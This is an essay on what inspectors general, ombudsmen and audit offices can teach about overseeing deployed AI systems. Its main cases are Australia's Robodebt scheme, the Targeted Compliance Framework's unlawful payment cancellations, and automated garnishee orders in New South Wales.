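# Lessons from inspectors general for ongoing oversight of deployed AI systems

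## What inspectors general, ombudsmen and audit offices can do

Inspectors general, ombudsmen and audit offices are permanent public bodies that examine how a government does its work and report what they find. Their work now includes artificial intelligence (AI). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. The agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that AI is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people. Automated decision-making is a wider term for the use of any software that makes all or part of a decision, from a fixed rule that calculates a debt to a machine-learning model.

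Inspectors general, ombudsmen and audit offices are permanent, so they can examine the same system year after year, unlike a one-off inquiry. That makes them a possible example to follow in overseeing AI after its release, including the products of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. How useful the example is depends on legal details, such as who can refuse a request for documents and what happens when an agency ignores a report.

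### Three kinds of watchdog

An inspector general audits and investigates one agency, or one city government, from a permanent office attached to it. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, reports that 70 inspectors general held posts under federal statute in July 2026. Most of them work under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Senate committee behind that Act objected to audit units that answered to the managers whose programmes they audited. Congress responded with an awkward arrangement in which an inspector general reports both to the head of the agency, who has general supervision of the office, and to Congress.

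A statute may require a review, Congress or the President may request one, or an inspector general may start one because of a tip or their own concerns. A review can be an audit, an inspection or an investigation. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs used all three to examine patients' waiting times, auditing several facilities across a regional network, inspecting one facility, and investigating employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures. Audits and inspections usually end in recommendations to the agency. An investigation examines individual conduct and can lead to prosecution or dismissal, though prosecutors and managers make those decisions, not the inspector general.

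An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and can recommend remedies but usually cannot order them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman covers the federal government. Under the *Ombudsman Act 1976* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025), the ombudsman must in principle investigate a complaint about a department's administrative action, but may decline if the complaint is frivolous, if the complainant knew of the matter more than a year earlier, or if the complainant has not yet raised it with the department. The ombudsman may also open an investigation without a complaint, known as an own-motion investigation. The ombudsman cannot investigate judges, the intelligence agencies, or decisions that ministers take personally.

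An ombudsman may criticise a department for breaking the law, or for correctly following a law or practice that is itself unreasonable, unjust or oppressive. The second ground matters for automated decisions because software can apply a bad rule accurately.

Audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Netherlands Court of Audit, examine a government's accounts and performance for parliament. The GAO belongs to the legislative branch and can compare many agencies, while an inspector general normally covers only one. It also writes the standards, known as the Yellow Book, that inspectors general must follow in their audits. Some of its work starts with requests from Congress. For instance, members of a House committee asked it to study how inspectors general handle alleged misconduct in their own ranks, and it recommended several changes. An audit office generally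 cannot make a department take its advice, so it relies on parliament's power to cut a budget or change a law.

### One review from start to finish

An inspector general can choose what to audit, for example whether software that flags benefit claims as suspicious works as well as the agency has told Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which now contains the 1978 Act, neither the agency's head nor the next officer in rank may prevent the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit. Some agencies have an exception on national security grounds.

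The auditors then ask for the contract, the test results, the error logs and the complaints from claimants. An inspector general has a right of timely access to all agency records and other materials on the programmes under review. Other laws do not override that right unless Congress has expressly named the inspector general in the restriction. The auditors may also compare different agencies' databases by computer without following the privacy procedures that normally apply, which helps if the software draws on several of them. The inspector general can also subpoena documents or data from the company that sold the software, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena.

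Inspectors general have less secure access to information held by federal agencies than to information held by others, because the U.S. Code does not let them use that subpoena against a federal agency. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the agency's head, who may be responsible for it. The only other recourse is to describe the obstruction in a report to Congress. Agencies have denied access to several inspectors general, so CIGIE, the council to which all the statutory inspectors general belong, asks Congress for a government-wide ban on spending public money to deny them access. Congress has so far dealt with such denials case by case, through conditions in spending bills.

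Software is harder to audit because a right to records covers only what somebody wrote down or a system logged. The Act does not expressly give a right to test a live system, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would probably have to rely on the general power to request information and assistance.

The 1978 Act is weakest on interviews. Inspectors general can take evidence under oath, but most cannot compel people outside their agency to testify. FEDmanager's *Watchdogs Testify Before HSGAC on IG Legislation* reports that Michael Horowitz, then inspector general of the Justice Department, told senators he could compel the department's employees to testify but not its contractors. Some people had resigned a few hours before a compulsory interview to avoid it. E&E News' *IGs seek subpoena clout* describes how Scott Pruitt resigned as head of the Environmental Protection Agency before investigators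 could interview him about matters that included his lease of a flat linked to a lobbyist. The inspector general's office recorded the result as "inconclusive".

Congress has given only some inspectors general the power to subpoena testimony. The Veterans Affairs office got it in 2022, but Congress had not extended it to all inspectors general when the Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) appeared. CIGIE names a few other offices that have the power and still wants it for the rest. Lacking it is a particular problem when reviewing software that an agency has bought, because the people who know how the product works may all work for the vendor.

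The Australian ombudsman has stronger powers over witnesses. The ombudsman can issue a written notice requiring any person, including a contractor or a former official, to produce documents or to attend and answer questions on oath. Witnesses cannot refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination or the confidentiality of legal advice to government, although prosecutors can use the answers against them only in a few narrow proceedings. The ombudsman's staff may enter a department's offices and, after giving notice, read its electronic records remotely. Parliament widened these rights of access in 2025. If a witness defies a notice, the Federal Court can order compliance.

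The ombudsman's weak point is political, because it loses the right to demand material if Australia's Attorney-General certifies that disclosure would be contrary to the public interest on certain grounds, such as national security or the secrecy of Cabinet deliberations. When ministers settled a scheme in Cabinet, the ombudsman may therefore find it easier to examine how the scheme works than how it came about.

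After gathering evidence, the watchdog writes a draft report and the agency replies. Under Australia's Ombudsman Act, a report may not criticise a department or person who has had no opportunity to make submissions. American auditors seek the agency's views under their professional standards. The practice catches errors, and it also gives the agency early warning and time to prepare its public response.

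Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general who sends an agency's head the final version of a document recommending corrective action must post it online within three days. The inspector general reports particularly serious or flagrant problems to the head at once, and the head must pass the report to Congress within seven days. In Australia, the ombudsman sends the report to the department and a copy to the minister. The ombudsman may also write a report for Parliament, which the minister must present within 15 sitting days.

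In the last stage, recommendation follow-up, the watchdog checks whether the agency did what the report advised. A US agency head has six months to decide on each recommendation in an inspector general's audit and twelve months from the report's date to complete any resulting action. Overdue items then appear in every twice-yearly report to Congress until the agency finishes them. But the law requires only a decision and lets the agency decide to do nothing, in which case the matter counts as complete as soon as the agency has decided.

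Australia relies on escalation because most of its ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. The ombudsman can ask a department what it intends to do about a recommendation and set a deadline for the reply. If the department does not act adequately within a reasonable time, the ombudsman may write to the Prime Minister and then send a report to both houses of Parliament. The exception is a recommendation that an agency refer a legal question to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The agency's head must do so, normally within 30 days, but the tribunal's opinion is only advisory.

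### The parts of independence

The Congressional Research Service points out that an inspector general's independence has no standard definition. It comes from separate legal provisions, and an office with strong protection under one may have little under another. The most important provisions cover appointment, removal, budget, choice of subject and the right to publish.

The President nominates 35 of the 70 US inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation, and the heads of the agencies under review appoint the other 35. Gary Kepplinger, a former general counsel of the GAO, argued that auditors are more independent the further removed the appointing authority is from the body they audit. Others reply that presidential appointment brings politics into the job. Australia's Governor-General appoints the ombudsman for up to seven years. The possibility of reappointment may give an ombudsman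 near the end of a first term a reason to avoid offending the government.

The two statutes differ most on removal. A US President can dismiss a presidentially appointed inspector general without proving misconduct. The law requires only that the President send both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). In early 2025 President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general without that notice. The Australian ombudsman can lose office only on grounds in the statute, chiefly misbehaviour or incapacity, and removal on those two grounds needs the agreement of both houses of Parliament. A few American posts have comparable protection. For example, removing the Postal Service's inspector general requires a cause such as neglect of duty and the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors.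 The usual argument against such rules is that they also protect an inspector general who is merely bad at the job.

Controlling an inspector general's budget is a less visible way to control the office. Inspectors general in the executive branch draw up their own budget estimates, and the President must show Congress both the original estimate and the amount he proposes. Those in larger agencies also have their own line in the federal budget, while those in smaller agencies are funded from the agency's account, where managers can more easily move the money.

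The American statute seems to protect inspectors general well when they choose subjects and publish reports, but they need staff and equipment to do either. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld the funds of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, and the council was almost completely closed for more than a month. The website that carries most inspectors general's reports went offline, along with several offices' own sites, even though the legal duty to publish had not changed.

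### Before launch, at intervals, or all the time

A check before launch tests a system before anyone depends on it. Periodic review means examining something at intervals, and the offices described above mostly do this. Continuous monitoring means examining evidence as it arises. Post-deployment monitoring is the broader term for collecting and examining evidence about how an AI system behaves in real use.

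The timing matters because some faults do not exist on launch day. Suppose a city buys software that ranks applications for housing, tests it on last year's forms and finds that it works. Eight months later, another office redesigns the form to ask for yearly instead of monthly income. The software reads the new figures as monthly, so the poorest applicants look comfortably off. No test before launch could have caught this, because the new form did not yet exist. An annual review would find the fault after up to a year of wrong refusals, while a daily check on the average income in the data would probably find it within a week.

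Many faults, however, are present from the start. Ng (2021), in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, discusses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the calculation of welfare debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reviewed it in 2017 and concluded that better design and user testing could have avoided many of its problems. Ng therefore calls for large programmes to be examined systematically before they begin, possibly by the ombudsman, and adds that the office would need technical expertise and proper funding to keep scrutinising them. The ombudsman followed up in 2019. Two years is a reasonable interval for checking whether a department has rewritten its letters and procedures, but an AI system can change many times in that period.

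The review could also take place when the system changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Caputo proposes requiring an agency to go through a new legal procedure when an update to an AI system in effect amends the rule the system applies. This would not have helped in the housing case, because nobody had changed the software.

Watchdogs might be able to monitor AI systems continuously themselves. The nearest American precedent is the data centre of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that looks for fraud and improper payments across many agencies' programmes. In 2025 Congress extended the committee's life to 2034. The Congressional Research Service notes that inspectors general who help to design an agency's anti-fraud procedures may later have to audit, and perhaps criticise, what they helped to build. A watchdog that designed the alarms on an AI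 system would presumably face the same conflict. Budget disputes could also interrupt the monitoring. When Congress fails to pass a budget, inspectors general's offices have to shut down while many of the operations they oversee carry on, and CIGIE has asked for the authority to keep working.

This section uses cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States because they are well documented. The selection therefore favours scandals and offices that publish a lot, and it largely misses watchdogs that never looked at a system, since they leave few records. The cases can show how a review works or fails, but they can't show how often either happens.

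## Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman and automated welfare decisions

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has twice investigated automated welfare decisions at length. In 2017 it examined Robodebt, which used an unlawful calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The office's report helped the government keep the scheme going. In 2025 it examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, which cut off 964 job seekers' payments without a decision that the law required, and this time it found that the agencies had broken the law. Both systems applied fixed rules written by officials and used no machine learning, so anyone with the rules and the statute could have worked out by hand what the software would do and whether the law allowed it.

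### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report fortnightly. The tax office holds a coarser record, the total that each employer reports paying over some period. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview of the Robodebt scheme, describes how the Department of Human Services compared the two records by computer. Where they differed, the department asked the person to explain online. If the person did not answer, could not explain the gap or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period, often the whole financial year, and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

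Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The employer has told the tax office only that it paid A$26,000 that year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the system finds A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 rules it out altogether, the system calculates a debt of 13 times A$500, or A$6,500, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to A$7,150, although the worker owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging over those 13 fortnights would have produced A$2,000 each and no debt, so the outcome could depend on how carefully an employer had filled in a form years earlier.

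Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch used to only prompt an officer to check the file and, if necessary, ask the employer for pay records. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that officers had investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year, and that the department expected about 783,000 interventions under the new system in 2016–17. The new system saved money largely because the department no longer asked employers for those records. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on income averaging.

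In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not fit a statute that required actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing to ministers recorded the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

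### The investigation of 2017

The ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation on 10 January 2017. Newspapers had been reporting plainly wrong debts for weeks, and people had also complained to the office directly. The office later told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017, a small number compared with the 20,000 letters that Human Services was sending each week. Richard Glenn was acting ombudsman from January to April, almost exactly the period of the investigation.

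The Ombudsman's staff could request documents under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, which set no penalty for an incomplete answer, or issue a notice under section 9, which it is an offence to ignore. They only used section 8. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, the Royal Commission suggested that the office had assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct and answer in good faith.

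The departments' emails from those weeks show that their answers were far from good faith. Many of the emails appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). On 30 January the ombudsman's office asked Human Services to comment on an outline of its report. One official told colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the ombudsman's staff were short of time and could paste in the department's wording. Another wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the passages on accuracy and fairness. Jason McNamara, a former senior official at the department, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the ombudsman, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022).

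Asking for comments was proper, because an ombudsman has to hear a department before criticising it. But the office sent this outline less than three weeks into the investigation, when it had only initial observations to defend, and the department's staff knew the system far better than the ombudsman's staff did.

Social Services held the most important documents. Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department, prepared to lead its first meeting with the ombudsman's staff on 16 January. She later testified that she was surprised to learn, only the day before, that Human Services was averaging income "as a last resort". She had her staff seek legal advice. The lawyer who took the call recalled being asked to find a legal basis for the practice. On 24 January she replied "on a general basis" that it was lawful, in a few lines that cited no statute or case.

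On 19 February Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging, old or recent. The same lawyer found the 2014 advice and told the policy staff that the request covered it. A policy official disagreed, arguing that Macleod had meant only averaging as a last resort. The lawyer's manager agreed with the lawyer, and the policy official then drafted a reply enclosing both pieces of advice. The version that reached Wilson on 23 February enclosed only the favourable one. She approved it, writing "Thanks – fine to go", and Macleod received it eleven minutes later.

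The next day, Macleod asked Social Services for the advice behind a reference to a change in the law in the February 2015 briefing to ministers, which Human Services had already given her office. This time the department handed over the 2014 advice, but claimed that legislation had become unnecessary because Human Services had later changed the scheme to let people correct the tax office's figures. The Royal Commission found this untrue, since the proposal had included the chance to correct the figures from the start. It also found that Social Services had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. The department's secretary wrote separately to assure the ombudsman that the system complied with the legislation.

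By March, the office had two conflicting pieces of advice and a ministerial briefing that supported the older one. Its staff did not believe the departments' account of how the two could be reconciled. A draft of the report raised the legality of averaging, but the version Glenn published on 10 April did not.

Glenn wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That qualification left the assurance with little meaning, because the system used averaging precisely when it lacked information. By that standard, the warehouse worker's A$6,500 debt would also count as accurate. Glenn added that incomplete information could affect the amount, and that averaging had overstated some debts and understated others. He also concluded that the system's business rules, the written instructions programmers use to build software, reflected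 the legal requirements.

The report was careful and did some good on everything except legality. It covered the confusing letters, the missing phone number, people's trouble finding old payslips and the treatment of vulnerable people. After the office raised concerns, Human Services stopped automatically adding the 10 per cent penalty for people who replied. Glenn made eight recommendations and wanted a full evaluation before the department expanded the system. He also thanked the department for its cooperation.

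### How the government used the report

Ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. They used it to rebut journalists, the opposition, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee that had made adverse findings. When the ombudsman's staff raised legality again in 2018, the departments replied that averaging relied on the best available evidence and applied only to people who had failed to supply anything better.

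The office returned to the scheme in April 2019 to check on its recommendations. Human Services had agreed to all eight, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on them. According to the Royal Commission, Human Services had dissuaded the office from mentioning legality at all. Even diligent follow-up can mislead because it measures an agency against the first report. If that report left out the main fault, a good result two years later makes the system look sounder than it is.

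The government had held better evidence for months. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the department could not lawfully work out entitlement by averaging employers' figures. Nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had been setting aside debts for the same reason, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and Human Services dealt with each case separately and kept averaging. In March 2019 the government's solicitors told Human Services, which was facing a challenge in the Federal Court, that no statute allowed it to presume a steady income.

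Litigation eventually ended the practice. Human Services avoided a ruling in the first case by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero. A second case followed, and the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A department can answer an ombudsman with an assurance, but in court it has to prove its case or give it up, which gave the applicants an advantage over the ombudsman.

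### Who was responsible for the failure

The Royal Commission, under the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It concluded that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" and had lent the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*. It found that Glenn had at least seven reasons to doubt the scheme's legality, including his own staff's disbelief. He could have commissioned outside legal advice or formally recommended that Human Services obtain some. Failing that, the commission thought he should have left the draft passage on legality in the investigation report.

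Glenn told the commission that he had stayed silent because he could not determine the point either way. His staff were concerned, he said, but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that he accepted in evidence that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal. Others from the office put more weight on the deception. The New Daily (2023) reported that the commission showed Macleod emails about the scheme's possible illegality that Human Services had never given her, and that she concluded the department had not taken part in good faith. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) likewise said the missing documents had made it harder for the office to decide whether the scheme was lawful.

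The missing documents explain why the office could not prove that averaging was unlawful, but not why it published nothing about its doubts, which came from documents it already had. Glenn seems to have considered only two options, declaring the scheme unlawful or leaving the subject alone. He could have truthfully reported that two departments had failed to show a lawful basis for a system that was sending out 20,000 letters a week. Ministers could not have cited that as an endorsement.

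The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates public sector corruption. After hearing more than 40 witnesses, the anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of Human Services, who had misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four, including Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official whom the Royal Commission had also found to have misled the ombudsman. She had taken over the subject only three weeks before Christmas 2016, and the evidence suggested that she had relied on a colleague's account of what happened in 2015.

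The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, and it concluded that the admissible evidence fell short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions that witnesses made during its investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. A similar limit applies to answers that the ombudsman compels. Compelled questioning therefore works well for finding out what happened but poorly as a deterrent. In this case, the formal finding came nine years after the emails, and its consequences for Wilson were reputational.

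### The powers in force since February 2025

Parliament responded to two of the Royal Commission's recommendations with the Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025, which took effect on 15 February 2025. The first change is a duty to assist, under which the head of an agency must ensure that the agency uses its best endeavours to help the ombudsman, and each member of staff has a matching duty. The Royal Commission had proposed this for investigations only. Fellows (2024), in *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, pointed out that Parliament's version covers all the ombudsman's functions, including preliminary inquiries and follow-up of recommendations.

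The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* says that to meet this duty public servants should, among other things, hand over anything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the ombudsman did not mention it. Under that rule, officials arguing in February 2017 about what Macleod had really meant would have had to hand over the material either way. An official who breaks the duty may have breached the public service's code of conduct and could be disciplined.

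The second change added remote access to the ombudsman's existing right to enter offices and inspect documents. Staff may also now copy what they find, and no longer have to arrange a visit with the department first. Iain Anderson, the ombudsman during the Royal Commission's hearings, had told it that the national audit office went directly into agencies' computer systems, while his office had to rely on what agencies chose to find. It is now an offence to fail to give the ombudsman's investigators reasonable facilities and assistance, which would normally include a working login and help finding files. For two elements of the offence, prosecutors do not have to prove a guilty state of mind.

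The offence covers obstructing access, and would not obviously catch an official who opened every file and then gave a false account of their contents, as Social Services did with the 2014 advice. Agencies and the ombudsman may also disagree about which material is relevant. In its explanatory memorandum, the government expected agencies to partition their systems so that the ombudsman would see only relevant material. Anderson objected that after Robodebt his office, and not the agency, had to decide what was relevant. An agency may also refuse remote access on security grounds, in which case investigators have to visit. The new rights cover records and, like those of American inspectors general, do not expressly include testing a live system.

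Civil Liberties Australia told the Senate committee that the changes were piecemeal, and that an ombudsman's office is effective only if the ombudsman is tough and the agency is willing to change its mind. Matthew Groves, a law professor, disagreed and called the bill a small, sensible step within a wider set of reforms. The events of 2017 support both views. Direct access would probably have uncovered the emails that Macleod never saw. But the office never used the compulsory power it already had or published its doubts, and no amendment could have made Glenn do either.

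The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also made a recommendation that addressed the software more directly: that the government consider creating a body, or enlarging an existing one, to monitor and audit the technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use of automated decision-making. The government accepted this, at least in principle, but the 2025 Act did not create such a body.

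### When the law changed and the software did not

The Targeted Compliance Framework, in use since July 2018, penalises job seekers who miss tasks required for their benefits, such as appointments and job applications. They receive demerits for missed tasks. A person with five demerits enters the "Penalty Zone" if an official then judges them capable of meeting the requirements. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and is responsible for the computer system. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, decides the penalties.

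Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found a third failure and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the law, so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for that person. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

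Nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official still decided only the old question, whether the person had an excuse, and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment at once. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations in this way, affecting 964 people. First Nations people were 46 per cent of those cut off, but about 16 per cent of the employment service's users. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

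The misunderstanding began while officials were drafting the amendment. The employment department thought the new wording only brought the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia came closest to catching the error in April 2021, when its staff asked what removing "must" would do and described a meeting as "critically important". The two agencies met within days, but the employment department repeated that nothing would change, and the ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the question again.

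Both agencies ran quality checks throughout, but none could have found this fault. The employment department reviewed the content of individual decisions and tested each software release against the business rules. The software followed those rules, but the rules no longer matched the Act. Services Australia had a system for spotting decisions that the law did not support, but its design assumed that the automatic step was lawful. Glenn had also relied on business rules in 2017. Testing against business rules shows an auditor whether programmers built what officials asked for. Somebody still has to check the rules against the statute, at the start and each time the statute changes.

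Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice about it and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and did not announce the change. The ombudsman judged that the department should have acted once it had the draft, and that by waiting it had left job seekers to bear the risk.

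This was one of several faults. The department's technical staff had found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. A similar error turned up later, and together the two affected 1,165 people. The repairs then caused a third error, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system for the department and concluded in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

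### The two reports of 2025

Staff of the employment department told the ombudsman's office about the cancellations on 27 November 2024, and the department's head wrote formally a week later. Anderson announced an investigation on 4 February 2025 and split it into two reports. In the first, published in August, he explicitly found that both agencies had acted contrary to law, the kind of statement Glenn had felt unable to make. He also criticised the employment department's head for not issuing a set of digital protections for job seekers that Parliament had required in 2022. The department had delayed the protections to fit in with wider work on automation that followed the Robodebt Royal Commission.

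The August report made seven recommendations, chiefly that cancellations should not resume until the department was satisfied that its processes and systems complied with the law. It also recommended ongoing checks of the system against legislation, training in how to exercise discretion, and prompt warnings to the ombudsman. The employment department accepted all seven and conceded that its oversight of the framework was fragmented across legal, policy and operational teams. Services Australia accepted the five addressed to it and agreed to write a protocol on who considers automation when new legislation is drafted.

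The Commonwealth Ombudsman's December report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the department was putting things right. By 1 December the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received A$872,963.80 between them. The average was about A$1,445, close to four weeks of benefit at the lowest ordinary rate, so most people probably got little more than the payment they had lost. The ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove how the government's mistake had affected them, much as Robodebt had left recipients to find the paperwork.

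Anderson's office also examined the private companies that set job seekers' tasks and record their failures. Officials were overturning a high proportion of these companies' decisions, but the ombudsman found that the department did not appear to be taking action against the companies on a similar scale. The department had also been rating companies "moderate" on criteria for which it had too little data to rate them. The report made eight recommendations, including that the department help people document their losses before it decides on compensation. The number of unlawful cancellations may grow. The report refers to concerns about cancellations under another section of the Act, and cites a *Guardian* analysis that put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

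### How much the new powers explain

The ombudsman plainly did better in 2025 than in 2017, but the dates make it hard to credit the new Act. The employment department's staff briefed the office eleven weeks before the Act took effect. The bill was already before Parliament, so officials may have anticipated the change, but agencies had begun to disclose problems earlier than that. *Apportionment Robodebt and Incapacity* (2023) quotes the ombudsman's account that Services Australia and Social Services reported a separate problem in February 2023 with the way they had divided income between periods. That was 20 months before the government introduced the bill, and the Robodebt Royal Commission was still taking evidence. Officials who had watched colleagues answer publicly for withheld documents had a strong reason to come forward, whatever the Ombudsman Act required. The same post criticises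 the ombudsman's resulting statement as slow and its conclusion as weak, so an agency's candour does not guarantee a forceful report.

The November 2024 briefing was not especially candid either. It came 14 months after the department first learned of the problem, and only a day before the department published statistics with a note that some payments might have been cancelled incorrectly. Ombudsman Anderson told the agencies that they should have informed him in July.

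The Act may have helped once the investigation was under way, because the new powers applied to existing investigations and the duty to assist was in force for nearly all of this one. But the office seems to have relied more on its old method of asking agencies for information than on its new powers to search for it. The August report mostly quotes written answers and emails that the agencies supplied. When the employment department sent no evidence that it had consulted other agencies about the amendment, the office recorded the gap and drew its conclusion.

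Two other differences probably mattered more. In 2017 the departments were defending the legality of a scheme that the government expected to produce large savings. By 2025 the employment department had already stopped the cancellations and had its own legal advice about them, so it had much less to hide. The ombudsman had also changed. In March 2023 Anderson told the Royal Commission that he would use all his existing powers where necessary, and in 2025 he was prepared to call the agencies' conduct unlawful.

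The office was no better at finding the fault. People who received a false Robodebt could often see that the figure was wrong, and hundreds complained. But a job seeker whose payment stopped after a third missed appointment had no way of knowing that the law now required an official to reconsider before cancelling it. A watchdog that waits for complaints will tend to miss faults of this kind, and the lawyers who found this one were working on something else. With remote access, the ombudsman's staff could now compare an agency's business rules with the current statute before anyone complains, if the office opens an investigation on its own initiative. Anderson has told the Senate committee that he does not expect to use remote access routinely.

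## The New South Wales Ombudsman and automatic debt recovery

Many people who received a Robodebt demand owed nothing, but many of the complaints to the New South Wales (NSW) Ombudsman about Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt agency, were about how it collected undisputed debts, usually unpaid fines. From January 2016 the agency used software to order banks to hand over the money in people's accounts, and for more than three years no official made the decision that the law required. Revenue NSW then had an official approve the software's choices, thousands at a time, and the ombudsman's office had to work out whether that made the process lawful. The system used fixed rules, apart from one machine-learning model that screened out vulnerable people.

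### From an unpaid fine to an empty account

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor, such as an employer or a bank, to pay the creditor instead. Only courts used to be able to make these orders, but since 1998 the state's Fines Act has let the debt agency make them itself. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), the report of the office's second investigation, members of parliament did not mention this power when they debated the Act. At first, staff issued the orders manually.

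The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the automated process in a statement of facts that the office and Revenue NSW wrote together. One program held the records of fines. Another applied more than 130 rules to every debtor each day to pick the next step for each. By the time it picked a garnishee order, the person had normally not paid after at least three notices, and restrictions on their driving licence or car registration had failed or were unavailable. Each night the system sent the four biggest banks a file of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. A bank that found a matching account transferred the amount owed, or the whole balance if the debt was larger. If the bank found too little money or no account, the software could try again later or try another bank. Revenue NSW gave no specific notice of an order before or after making it, so people typically found out when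 their money was gone.

The agency issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11. In 2018–19 it issued more than 1.6 million, aimed at about 237,500 people. In 2019–20 it sent banks about 1.07 million orders and recovered A$11.5 million by garnishee, less than A$11 for each order. Sending that many orders made sense only because each one cost the agency almost nothing.

### Complaints about something else

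Complaints to the ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. People had found at a supermarket till that they could not pay, or had no money for the bus home. Some said Revenue NSW's staff had told them to borrow from relatives. The agency had begun refunding A$100 to anyone who pleaded hardship, so that they could buy food. By mid-2014 the ombudsman's office had suggested that the agency leave a minimum sum in every account. The agency did not do so that year or the next, and the office opened a formal investigation in March 2016.

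That investigation was about hardship. The complainants "didn't even know about" the automation, Paul Miller, the current ombudsman, later said, as quoted by Information Age. His office did not know at first either, and learned how far the process was automated only by questioning the agency. The office traced the hardship people complained about to a legal fault that they could not have seen.

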